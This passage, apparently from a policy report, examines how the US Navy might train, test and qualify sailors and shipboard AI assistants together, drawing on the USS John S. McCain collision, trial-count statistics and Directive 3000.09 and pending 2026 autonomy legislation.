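Still, the evidence partly supports him. The AI in the opening example is equally accurate on patrol and in battle, but its alarms are mostly false on patrol and almost all real in battle. The assistant that Dstl and CAE tested gave advice that mostly looked sensible, yet under high demand people who had it investigated fewer threats. A test of the software alone would have missed both problems. A navy could reasonably refuse to put an unreliable classifier on watch, and treat a reliable one as unproven until sailors have used it in conditions like those at sea.

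### How far the results apply to a sailor on watch

Sailors didn't adopt some earlier Navy systems, partly because these were hard to use or didn't seem to help with the mission. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming for the U.S. Navy* (Wong, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) describes an effort to avoid repeating this. In 2022 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had listed 57 research objectives for human-AI teaming, far more than the Navy could pursue. A workshop of 23 human-factors scientists, computer scientists and active-duty sailors reduced them to five priorities, some for the near term and others for later. The sailors' participation matters because much of the existing evidence comes from people who aren't sailors.

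Horowitz and Kahn defend using members of the public as participants by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification. That is a fair point about the basic task, and their time limits of 7 and 10 seconds are close to the 9 to 15 seconds that the captain of USS *Mason* described. But their participants had only just learned to tell the aircraft apart, while a qualified watchstander has months or years of practice. The participants also decided alone, whereas a sailor may have a tactical action officer (TAO) waiting for an answer. The sailor may find it harder to contradict the software in front of a superior, or easier if the superior already has doubts.

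A bigger difference between the experiments and a real watch is how often the advice is wrong. About half the recommendations in the aircraft experiments were wrong, whereas an assistant on a quiet watch might be right several hundred times in a row. If Lyell and Coiera's finding holds at sea, a sailor would be more likely to accept a mistake on that watch than in an experiment where mistakes are common. The cadets' 8 percent could therefore be much too low for a watchstander who has seen the AI label airliners correctly all month.

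Tiredness could change the result by making a sailor trust the AI more or less. A sailor in the sixth hour of a night watch might accept a label because checking it takes effort, or ignore an alarm because the last ten were false. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and anxiety of a real crisis, and the cadets' 12-minute questionnaire couldn't either.

The aircraft experiments also tested only one kind of automation bias, in which people act on bad advice. They could not test whether people fail to act because the AI raised no alarm. On a ship, a busy sailor could miss a missile among the 985 tracks the AI had called harmless, having little reason to look at them.

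## Training and qualifying the sailor and the AI over a career

People in the aircraft-identification experiments had five practice rounds before the AI began advising them. A navy employs a sailor for years, so it can choose when the sailor first works with an AI, how the two practice, and what each must demonstrate before a captain relies on them. Navies already have a system for deciding who may stand a watch, and most ideas for qualifying an AI draw on it.

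### How a US sailor qualifies for a watch

Training starts ashore. Alfaro (2026), in *Ready*, describes the Navy's school for operations specialists, who work many of the consoles in the combat information center (CIC). Students learn to manage contacts in a classroom, then finish in a simulated CIC with scenarios based on the fighting in the Red Sea. One graduate, Chance Clark, finished the school in November 2022. By September 2024 he was standing watch as identification supervisor on the destroyer USS *Spruance*, which fought off one attack during his watch.

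Aboard ship, a sailor works through a personnel qualification standard (PQS) for each watch. An older Navy training text, *Personnel Qualification Standards*, describes a PQS as the minimum knowledge and skill for the job, and adds that the program "is not designed as a training program." A Navy Reserve guide lists its three parts: fundamentals, systems and watchstations. Someone already qualified signs for each item. The sailor often then faces an oral board of two to eight people, after which the captain or a delegated officer approves the qualification. An older edition of the US Navy's *Surface Force Training Manual* provides for cases where the captain suspects that a qualification isn't valid.

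Ships can adapt a qualification standard to the equipment they carry. In a qualification package for human-resources officers, MyNavy HR (2023) tells commands to delete whatever covers equipment they don't have, add whatever is unique to them, and get the commanding officer's approval. Some standards apply to a single version of a program. NETC's *PQS Quali-FIRE* (2026), a newsletter from the Navy's training command, lists three standards for different versions of the software that controls Tomahawk cruise missiles. Qualifying a sailor to work with one version of an AI would therefore have an administrative precedent.

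Training depends a lot on how well each ship teaches. According to The Maritime Executive's *US Navy releases fleetwide readiness review*, a 2017 review found that the basic course for junior officers had time for only half the material they needed to qualify, so they had to learn the rest on board.

### The *John S. McCain*: qualified sailors and unfamiliar controls

The review followed a series of accidents, including the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*'s collision with a tanker in the Singapore Strait on August 21, 2017. The destroyer's captain had ordered a struggling helmsman to share his controls with a second sailor, and the ships collided five minutes later. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

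PassageMaker reprints the 27 findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. The second sailor, the lee helmsman, was supposed to take only the throttles, but control of the steering also moved to his console, probably because of something a sailor did at that console. The steering never failed. When the captain ordered the ship to slow, the lee helmsman pulled back only one throttle. He didn't know the controls for the two propellers were no longer linked, and the uneven thrust turned the ship faster toward the tanker. An emergency button would have restored steering control and probably prevented the collision, but nobody pressed it.

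Some of the sailors on *McCain*'s bridge were on loan from the cruiser USS *Antietam*, which had significantly different steering controls. Marine Corps Times' *Sailors driving the McCain were not qualified to be on watch* (2017) reports that the watch list showed two of them as qualified, but the dates beside their names were the dates they had come aboard. The lee helmsman, also from *Antietam*, had qualified on *McCain* within a few weeks of arriving, but this was of little use because even the senior person responsible for training standards didn't understand how to transfer control between consoles. In *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017), the US Navy concedes that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to use the console in a steering emergency.

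*McCain* is good evidence that signing off a sailor's qualification doesn't give the sailor knowledge the signer lacks. A ship with a new AI would have the same problem at first, because nobody aboard would have worked with the AI long enough to judge someone else's skill with it.

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* blames the collision mainly on poor Navy oversight, which led to both insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The ship's written instructions didn't explain how to transfer control, the lee helmsman was acutely tired, and the touch screens made mistakes more likely. Better controls might have prevented the collision even with a badly trained crew. After the NTSB's report, the Navy decided to replace touch-screen throttles with mechanical ones, according to Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*.

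The console wasn't an AI either. Its rules were fixed, so a good manual could have explained them, whereas no manual could list everything a learned model might do. But the lesson about versions readily applies to AI. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* compares the differences between ships' control systems to those between Windows 10 and Windows 11, and warns that a sailor who qualifies on one version may not be able to operate another safely. It also asks whether upgrades come with new training.

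In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the NTSB wanted sailors to demonstrate that they could use every function of the bridge system, including moving control between all its stations. A watchstander with an AI assistant would similarly need to show that they can take a job back from the AI and hand it over again while the screen is full of aircraft.

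### What the sailor would do at each stage

The U.S. Naval Institute article on AI wingmen proposes that student pilots start flying with autonomous aircraft in flight school. Students learn formation flying beside a lead aircraft that holds a steady course, and an autonomous aircraft could be the lead. This would save instructors' time and let students gain experience they could use throughout their careers. A student at the operations specialist school could similarly have an AI assistant at a console in the simulated combat information center.

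There is a good argument for teaching students to label tracks by hand and introducing the AI assistant only once they do it well. Someone who has never identified an aircraft unaided has little basis for disagreeing with an AI's label. The West Point cadets who resisted wrong AI advice better than civilians had also been better at the task before they saw any advice.

Clark says his training worked "like muscle memory," which is ideal for finding the right button under stress. The Army had also drilled its Patriot crews thoroughly, but they lacked practice at noticing when a label might be wrong.

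**Simulator work.** The Office of Naval Research's *Manpower, Personnel, Training, & Education* (2025) describes a study of "unguided exploration", in which people get free time to play with an uncrewed system without an assigned task. Alex Kniffin, at a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, leads the study, which compares the performance, decisions and stress of these people with those of people who get further structured lessons. The researchers are concerned that, because uncrewed systems are expensive and scarce, sailors train only on the most likely situations and may not adapt when something else happens.

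Playing with a shipboard assistant should be easier, because software is easy to copy. A sailor could spend an hour trying to fool it, as Wood recommends, by sending a simulated airliner off its route, switching off the transponder or adding rain. Sailors could plausibly discover limits this way that no instructor had thought to teach, though they might discover only the limits they find amusing.

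**Shipboard qualification.** The U.S. Naval Institute article recommends that the Navy make time to certify aviators and autonomous systems together, probably in the squadrons where pilots learn a particular aircraft or in the operational fleet. On a ship, the simplest way to do this would be to add AI to the qualification standards that sailors already complete.

The Navy recently did this with electrical safety. In 2025 it found that young sailors were getting a disproportionate number of electric shocks, so it added new safety material to nearly 60 existing standards. No sailor in a relevant job could then qualify without learning it. Judging by NETC's dates, this took about four months. A standard for an identification supervisor could likewise require the sailor to explain what each of the AI's labels means, catch a wrong one, and run the station after the AI fails. The junior watchstander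 on the carrier off Virginia might not have raised a false alarm if someone had asked them to explain what each label meant.

In advanced tactical training, experienced sailors would practice against an opponent who is trying to defeat the AI. *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Navy's new autonomy center is supposed to develop tactics and test uncrewed systems against realistic threats, including when communications are poor or unavailable. A similar exercise for a CIC might have one team design attacks while another team and its AI try to stop them. The fleet would then learn some of the AI's weaknesses before an enemy did.

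*Addressing AI's Operational Challenges*, a 2021 paper from CNA, which runs the Navy's federally funded analysis center, suggests that junior enlisted sailors could help develop tactics. Officers now develop most new air-combat tactics, partly because the aircraft are expensive to fly. In a virtual environment, a junior sailor could try hundreds of ideas, and the sailors who use an AI every night may well know best how it behaves.

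RUSI, the British defense institute, considers an understanding of probability and confidence levels a crucial command skill, though it doesn't think commanders need to be AI experts. A captain without that understanding could easily approve a "99 percent accurate" classifier without realizing that most of its alarms on a quiet patrol will be false. RUSI also repeats a complaint, which it calls anecdotal, that the British Army often steers its most numerate officers into procurement and that majors it selects for staff college are frequently in the bottom quarter for numeracy.

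A future captain would use the AI to rehearse decisions about authority, such as writing preset engagement rules, running them against recorded traffic, and choosing which jobs the AI may do unprompted. RUSI advises acting on intuition when it agrees with the data and investigating when it doesn't. This is sensible when a captain has eight minutes to identify an aircraft, but of little use when there are only twelve seconds.

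### How an AI might qualify

The U.S. Naval Institute article proposes limiting each AI to a particular aircraft and mission, and making the tests harder as the AI improves. The Navy is used to this taking a long time. It began planning for uncrewed aircraft on carriers in 2006, and when the article appeared, it expected the first, the Stingray tanker, to be ready in 2024 and to do only a narrow range of jobs.

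The table compares the scheme for sailors with a possible one for a shipboard AI. The right-hand column combines several people's proposals with some extrapolation.

| | Sailor | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the qualification covers | One watch, on the equipment that ship has | One task, such as labeling airliners, on one software version |
| Tests | Signed items, sometimes a written exam, then an oral board | Graded runs on recorded and simulated tracks that it hasn't trained on |
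| Supervised practice | Stands watch beside a qualified sailor | Labels live tracks without affecting the watch, and the crew compares its labels with their own |
| Authority | The captain or a delegated officer approves each watch | The captain approves each task separately, with limits on place, time and weapons |
| When to requalify | After moving to a ship with different equipment | After any update that could change its behavior, or in waters unlike those in its tests |

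The oral board is the hardest part of a sailor's qualification to copy for an AI. Officers can question a sailor for an hour and learn a lot about how the sailor would handle situations they never mention, because someone who can explain why a transponder might fail can usually cope with several other failures. An AI could give a perfect explanation and still mislabel the next aircraft. The officers would have to test it on far more cases, because its good answers in some cases reveal less about how it would do in others.

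The U.S. Naval Institute article proposes three roles for maintaining and overseeing the AI, adapted from a business book on AI. *Trainers* would manage and clean the data, watch for changes in the AI's performance, and correct errors in the software. *Explainers* would work out why the AI made its decisions and explain them in terms aviators could follow. *Sustainers* would check that it still met legal, ethical and policy requirements, approve new versions before use, and override decisions that went beyond its limits. Under this proposal, these people would come from a new group of warrant officers who operate the Stingray. Unlike other naval aviators, these officers don't have to compete for promotion, so they can spend a career becoming experts.

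Removing one station from a three-section watch could save a destroyer three people, but carrying one trainer, one explainer and one sustainer would use up that saving. The article proposes keeping sustainers at a higher level, such as the air wing, and several destroyers could similarly share them. Shared sustainers could approve updates, but someone on another ship couldn't override a mistaken shot in a 35-second engagement. Only the people in the CIC could do that, so they would need some of a sustainer's knowledge.

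### Whether the institution is ready

In 2021, CNA mainly criticized the Navy for planning carefully for the machines but hardly at all for the people who would work with them. In one of the six sets of strategy documents CNA reviewed, the Navy defined intelligent autonomous systems as a combination of autonomy, uncrewed systems and AI, with no mention of people. In a memorandum on Project Overmatch, which aims to connect the Navy's crewed and uncrewed forces, the Chief of Naval Operations told one part of his staff to provide "a novel force" but gave the personnel branch no similar instruction about the people in that force.

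CNA also doubted that the Navy's careers were flexible enough. The Navy assigns most people to an occupation early on, promotes officers on a fixed timetable, and often teaches people skills before or after they need them. In practice it treats sailors of the same occupation and rank as interchangeable. This may be reasonable for radar operators on identical ships, but two sailors with the same rank could have very different experience with AI. One might have spent a year learning when to doubt a version that the other had never used.

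RUSI thinks trust has to exist at the level of the institution as well. It identifies five things people must trust: the decision to use AI for a given purpose, the data, the way the AI processes the data, its output, and the organization around it. RUSI says these multiply, so if trust in any one is zero, overall trust is zero. Taken literally, five scores of 0.9 would give an overall score of only 0.59. But RUSI doesn't say how to measure any of them, so this is better read as a warning that a good classifier can't make up for an organization that nobody trusts to maintain it.

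The best example of institutional trust in RUSI's paper is about packing parachutes. When the French Army began using machines to pack them, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the machines. The Army then required the machine's supervisor to jump with a parachute chosen at random from those it had packed, which helped restore confidence. The soldiers didn't need to understand the machine, because they could see that someone who did was willing to risk his life on it. A navy could similarly send an AI's developers to sea with it. They would usually risk less than the supervisor did, since few deployments involve a missile attack, but they would at least see how a tired crew used their software.

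By late 2026 the US Navy had put several relevant pieces in place:

- In February 2024 it created an enlisted occupation called robotics warfare, with a "small and selective" first group, according to Correll (2024), in *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating*. The Office of Naval Research has funded studies of what these sailors, and officers in a matching specialty, need to know.
- The Naval Postgraduate School has a new master's degree in AI. In GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy's Push for Trustworthy AI at the Tactical Edge*, Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner says that headquarters staff must understand how an AI arrives at its recommendations.
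- On September 24, 2026, the Navy opened the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center in Virginia, which will develop concepts, train sailors, and test and field new technology.

The new occupation, the center and the master's degree are real progress on CNA's complaint. Admiral Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, wrote when the center opened that autonomous warfare "cannot remain the expertise of a small community", as Harper reports. Ceder (2026), in *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat*, quotes him saying that "a prototype is not combat power" until a trained sailor can use it with the right support. But none of the three measures qualifies a sailor to share a CIC watch with an AI. The occupation and the center are mainly about uncrewed vehicles, the center is still working toward full capability, and a master's degree reaches relatively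 few officers.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an AI fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. Its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly look for the highest *p* that would still give such a clean record at least a 5 percent chance, the conventional cutoff. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the highest *p* is about 3/*n*.

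If the AI completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 percent, so it could still plausibly fail once in every 100 trials. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if it fails once.

A ship that practiced against one live target a week would take 58 years to complete 3,000 trials. Simulators are much faster. If each trial takes ten minutes and includes a sailor, 3,000 trials need 500 hours, which ten consoles could finish in a little over a week. Trials of the software alone could be faster still. RUSI reports that ARTUµ, a US Air Force AI, went through more than a million simulations in just over a month. Those simulations were for training, so they don't count as tests, but they show how quickly computers can run them.

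However, the formula applies only to trials that represent what the AI will face. A million simulations without a failure would give an upper bound of three failures per million simulated attacks, but testers would still know very little about how the AI would handle a real attack with a kind of jamming that the simulator left out. The trials also have to differ from one another. If testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the AI's success depends almost entirely on the scenario, they have effectively done 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

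*McCain*'s steering console shows how a long record can mislead. According to gCaptain, the bridge system operated for years without a major incident while sailors worked around its faults. Those years presumably included a lot of ordinary steering and very few hurried transfers of control in heavy traffic, so they were weak evidence of how the system would perform in the Singapore Strait.

### When an update arrives or a sailor changes ships

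An update that changes how the AI behaves can make earlier trials irrelevant, because they tested a different model. Lockheed Martin says its sonar AI at the RIMPAC exercise took less than five minutes to retrain. If a navy wanted 3,000 trials with a sailor before using each new version, testing would take thousands of times as long as retraining.

Rerunning the old trials is a good way to find out whether the update has broken something. Passing them is weaker evidence that the new version is safe, since the developers may have adjusted the model until it passed those cases. Testers would have to keep some cases secret or make new ones. A navy might also retest only what an update could affect, so that a new font would need much less testing than a retrained classifier.

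RUSI suggests borrowing the idea of "continuing trustworthiness" from aviation, where operators have to keep showing that an aircraft is fit to fly even after it has passed a test. For an AI, this would mean checking its accuracy throughout a deployment as well as after updates, because the traffic around the ship can change even when the software doesn't.

A captain could instead forbid updates for the whole deployment. The crew would then learn one version thoroughly, but they couldn't update it if an enemy introduced a new drone in the second month. The best compromise might be to allow urgent updates for advice and keep the older, tested version for anything connected to a weapon. The crew would then have to remember which version was handling which task, and similar confusion about which station controlled the steering contributed to the *McCain* collision.

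The same problem arises when a sailor changes ships, because their habits fit the old ship's AI. For example, they may have learned that its labels were excellent near coastlines, when the new ship's version is poor there. This is worse than having no habits, because the sailor won't know to ask about the difference.

One way to deal with this is to run both versions on the same 10,000 recorded tracks and pick out the ones they label differently. If there are 60, the sailor can study all of them in an afternoon and see where the old habits no longer work. The sailor would stand supervised watches only after that. The captain shouldn't treat the sailor's arrival date as the qualification date, as happened on *McCain*'s watch list.

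Fewer transfers would help too. RUSI thinks militaries move people too often for teams to build trust, and suggests managing a senior headquarters team as a unit. The Navy could try to keep an AI and a destroyer's most experienced watchstanders together through a whole deployment. Sailors need varied experience to earn promotion, so this would conflict with the career paths CNA describes unless the Navy changed those too.

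### Keeping the skill to work without the AI

CNA expects human-machine teams to need near-constant training as the technology changes, and warns that this would greatly increase the cost of skills that fade. A watchstander has to practice both working with the latest AI and doing the job when it fails, and time spent on one isn't available for the other.

The obvious way to maintain a sailor's manual skills is to schedule regular watches without the AI. A sailor who stood two four-hour watches a day, one in ten of them without the AI, would get manual practice every five days. But if the AI normally lets one sailor cover two stations, each of those practice watches needs a second qualified sailor. The ship could hold them in a simulator or in quiet waters, when a second sailor is easier to find, but they would then give the least practice for the conditions in which losing the AI would be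 most dangerous.

A smaller watch can also keep sailors from learning skills in the first place. Clark became an identification supervisor less than two years after leaving school, and a tactical action officer (TAO) usually has many more years of experience. People get that experience partly by doing junior jobs beside someone senior. If an AI takes over tracking, the Navy loses a job in which future identification supervisors learn what a bad track looks like. RUSI likewise says that even smaller headquarters must keep roles in which future commanders can gain experience.

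The Navy might have to keep some jobs that an AI could do, purely because people learn from them. That would be odd to defend in a budget, since the Navy would pay for those jobs immediately but not benefit until ten years later, when it needs experienced tactical action officers (TAOs).

### Drills with planted AI errors

An accurate AI gives its sailor little practice at catching mistakes. Instructors could fix this by planting mistakes in exercises. They might have the AI label an airliner hostile, lose track of a missile, or give a confident explanation based on a broken sensor. NETC reports that the Navy is developing similar drills, without AI, for electrical safety. They are built around violations of the procedures for isolating equipment before maintenance.

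Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate aids gives some reason to expect planted errors to work. But a sailor who sees ten planted errors for every real one may start to distrust a good system. Instructors could prevent some of this distrust by telling the crew afterward which errors were planted and how often the AI really fails.

When scoring a sailor, instructors also have to count the correct labels the sailor rejects, because someone who rejected every label would catch every planted error. They would need quite a lot of cases as well. By the same reasoning as before, a sailor who catches ten planted errors out of ten could still miss about one in four.

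Planting errors on a live watch would be more realistic but much riskier, because the crew might dismiss a real missile as another test or fire at an aircraft that an instructor had labeled hostile. These drills would be safer in simulators, or on consoles that can't send orders to the weapons. The errors should also resemble those that the particular AI makes, because sailors who train only on errors invented by instructors may not learn to spot the AI's own.

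### From routine tasks to weapons

An AI's good record on routine work is weak evidence that it will stop a missile. RUSI points out that militaries rarely fight, whereas a bank can check its trading software against the market every day.

But routine traffic is quite good evidence about a different error from missing a missile, which is firing at the wrong aircraft. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be unacceptable here, because a ship that meets 2,000 contacts a day, as in the earlier example, would fire wrongly about twice a day. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a wrongful shot, and ten ships on 180-day deployments would meet 3.6 million harmless contacts. The AI could record what it would have fired at, with no connection to the weapons, and the crew could check its decisions later.

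The trials wouldn't be fully independent, since many of those contacts would be the same airliners on the same routes. Peacetime traffic also contains few of the friendly aircraft most at risk in a war, such as a damaged fighter returning by an unexpected route with a broken IFF transponder. Testers could add those cases in a simulator. A navy might still find out quite cheaply, without staging a battle, that an AI isn't ready, because an AI that would have shot down an airliner in routine traffic has failed.

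Testing for missed missiles is harder because the evidence has to come mostly from simulations, test ranges and the few real attacks that navies have recorded, and an enemy will try to attack in a way that none of these include.

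## Rules on human judgment, testing and responsibility

Pentagon policy partly determines how much testing an AI needs before it may fire. The main rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers both weapons that choose their own targets and weapons whose software only helps an operator choose them, so it would apply to much of what an AI might do on watch.

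### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's best-known provision requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not define "appropriate". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service reads the phrase as requiring people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not necessarily to control it by hand. On that reading, a captain who studies the local air traffic, activates preset engagement rules and keeps watching for changes could comply without approving each shot.

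A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though software may find and rank targets and time the shot. A weapon that can select and engage targets without further help once someone activates it is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. The Auto-Special setting on Aegis therefore appears to be autonomous, while the settings that keep a sailor in the loop are semi-autonomous.

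The directive counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific group, so a tactical action officer (TAO) who approves fire on four approaching missiles with one order is probably still using a semi-autonomous weapon. A weapon set to fire on "anything low, fast and closing" is autonomous, because that phrase describes a general class of targets.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three before the military puts them into use. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon's policy chief are among the three both times. But the directive exempts some weapons from this review, including those that defend a crewed ship. To qualify, a weapon must be supervised by an operator and engage equipment ("materiel") in local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks.

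An incoming missile clearly counts as "materiel". A crewed fighter is harder to classify because it is equipment with a pilot inside, and the directive leaves the definition of the term to a Pentagon dictionary. The table applies these rules to a paired watch. Its answers are interpretations, since the Pentagon has not published a ruling on such a watch.

| What the AI does | Likely category | Senior review? |
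|---|---|---|
| Writes the log or summarizes the last four hours | Not a weapon system | No |
| Labels tracks and recommends a missile, and the TAO chooses the target | Semi-autonomous, if it is part of the weapon system | No |
| Fires on incoming missiles under the captain's rules, and the sailor can stop it | Supervised autonomous defense of a crewed ship | No |
| Fires on an unidentified aircraft 100 kilometers away | Autonomous, and perhaps not local or time-critical defense | Probably |
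| Fires on an enemy ship or a launcher ashore without an operator choosing the target | Autonomous and offensive | Yes |
| Fires when nobody can intervene | Autonomous and unsupervised | Yes |

The ship-defense exemption would cover the case where human approval is hardest, when a missile leaves the crew only seconds to respond. It would also let a navy make large changes without a new senior review. For example, a navy could replace a fixed identification rule with a learned model, as long as the system still only defended the ship under supervision.

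The second is cutting the number of sailors on watch. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The definition doesn't specify how many operators must be watching or what else they may be doing. A weapon would still meet it if the only sailor on watch were reading a log when the system fired.

An exempt weapon must still be tested. The directive requires realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and further tests after software changes to check that safety features still work. The services must certify that operators have had suitable training. The display must make clear which actions belong to the operator and which to the system, and give accurate feedback on the system's status. These requirements would have been better met if the Patriot crew had understood what "ready" would do in automatic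 mode, or if *Gettysburg*'s screens had shown a warning that IFF was unreliable.

The directive requires testers to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," but it sets no maximum failure rate and leaves officials to decide what is acceptable. Depending on their decision, a program manager could comply after 300 trials without a failure or only after 3,000. Testers must also confirm that they can quickly reprogram an AI with new data, which makes updates during a deployment more likely.

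The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in an urgent military need. The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, now requires written notice to Congress within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected length of the waiver (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The provision does not give Congress the power to stop the waiver.

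### The push for speed in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell around September 3, but no replacement seems to have appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

The new version may be looser. Trump's memorandum told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI while "maintaining rigorous oversight", but did not specify who would provide that oversight, as Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) points out. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 120 days to change its buying procedures so that it could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. This might get better models onto a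 destroyer sooner but leave its crew less time to learn each one.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already argued in a January AI strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The argument has some merit. If a better classifier would stop a missile that the present system misses, a year of extra testing could lead to the loss of a ship. But the argument is much stronger for a tool that drafts reports than for one that fires weapons, because a crew can correct a bad report.

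The same month, Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with actions that *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) calls unprecedented and coercive.

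A supplier's limits on how its model may be used could affect a watch that uses a commercial language model. Suppose the model only explains labels while a separate fixed rule fires the missile. The supplier and the Navy might disagree about whether the model is part of a fully autonomous weapon, particularly if the sailor relies on its explanation when deciding whether to stop the shot. They would need to settle this before the ship sailed. If suppliers must accept any lawful use, only the law and the Pentagon's own policy limit how the model is used, so a weaker directive would matter more.

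### What Congress has proposed

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the 2027 defense bill. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the text would essentially ban using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment." The bill would write the directive's most important phrase into law but would not make it much clearer.

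The committee's text is more specific about how to build and test the weapons. According to Liang, operators would need ways to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record why it chose a target. The Pentagon's operational testing office would make sure weapons work in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the office might have to do more testing with far fewer people.

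The text would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. US destroyers don't carry nuclear weapons, so this ban would not affect their combat information centers (CICs).

The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" comes from Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot. The committee adopted a Kelly amendment and included large parts of a bill he had written with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, although most of the committee's text follows another bill, by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Kelly then voted against the whole defense bill because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the war with Iran.

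Kelly's stand-alone U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, defines the phrase as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the situation in which the weapon is operating, supervise or stop its use of force, and make sure it complies with the law. But the bill adds the qualifier "when appropriate given system design" to the ability to supervise or stop the use of force, and to its requirements for supervision, a means of stopping the weapon and manual control. A manufacturer could therefore leave out a stop button and argue that the design made one inappropriate.

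The bill would bar the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon until the director of operational testing had certified it. This rule covers only weapons that can select and engage targets "without human supervision", and Auto-Special has a supervisor. Under another clause, nothing in the bill may be read as prohibiting supervised weapons that intercept incoming threats. A paired watch that only defended its ship could therefore probably avoid certification, though the bill's training and design requirements would still apply.

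Another U.S. Senate bill, Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026), would apply to more of the watch's work. It covers AI that creates, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The assistant in the invented watch might well be covered, since it chose what to show the sailor and recommended an interceptor. The bill would require the Pentagon to write clear rules on who commands each such system. CSIS, a Washington research center, similarly argues that the Pentagon should treat targeting software as a weapon system. Both proposals address a real gap, because advice can influence a decision.

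None of this was law by early December. The House Armed Services Committee's version, approved on June 5, would tell the Pentagon to update its policy with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave it more discretion. In the Senate, a July 14 motion to take up the defense bill got 50 votes to 46, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), short of the 60 it needed.

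Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate each released a new version of the defense authorization bill on December 8, with differences still to settle. The House text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes regional weapons-testing centers and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. The Senate committee's rules and Kelly's amendment would take effect only if they were in the text that both chambers passed and the president signed.

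### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's 2022 policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can be involved by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting its limits beforehand. The British government also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, a firmer position than the American one. In practice, the two policies would probably treat ship defense alike, and both navies use Phalanx.

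Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under a UN treaty on conventional weapons, in a group that decides by consensus. Drafts from 2025 called for human judgment and control suited to the context, and for limits on what a weapon can target, where, and for how long. A captain would come close to what those drafts describe by letting an AI fire only on sea-skimming missiles, within 30 kilometers, for the ten hours of an attack. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks, but by the end of 2025 the group had not agreed on a binding treaty.

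### Who answers for a wrongful shot

Suppose a destroyer is fighting off drones and missiles at night. The captain has activated a rule under which the ship fires on hostile tracks below 100 meters. A friendly helicopter returns early with a broken transponder, and the ship's learned classifier, updated two weeks before, labels it a hostile drone. The sailor on watch has four seconds to object but is busy with another track, and the ship shoots the helicopter down.

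The directive requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. These three roles roughly match those of the captain, the TAO and the sailor.

If the sailor had heard that the helicopter was returning and forgot to pass it on, investigators could reasonably find negligence. If the sailor had only a confident label from the AI and four seconds to act, the directive is of little help because it doesn't define how much checking counts as appropriate care. It is also unclear how to judge a sailor who qualified on the old version of the system. The services have to certify that operators are trained, so whoever put that sailor on watch after the update should share the blame.

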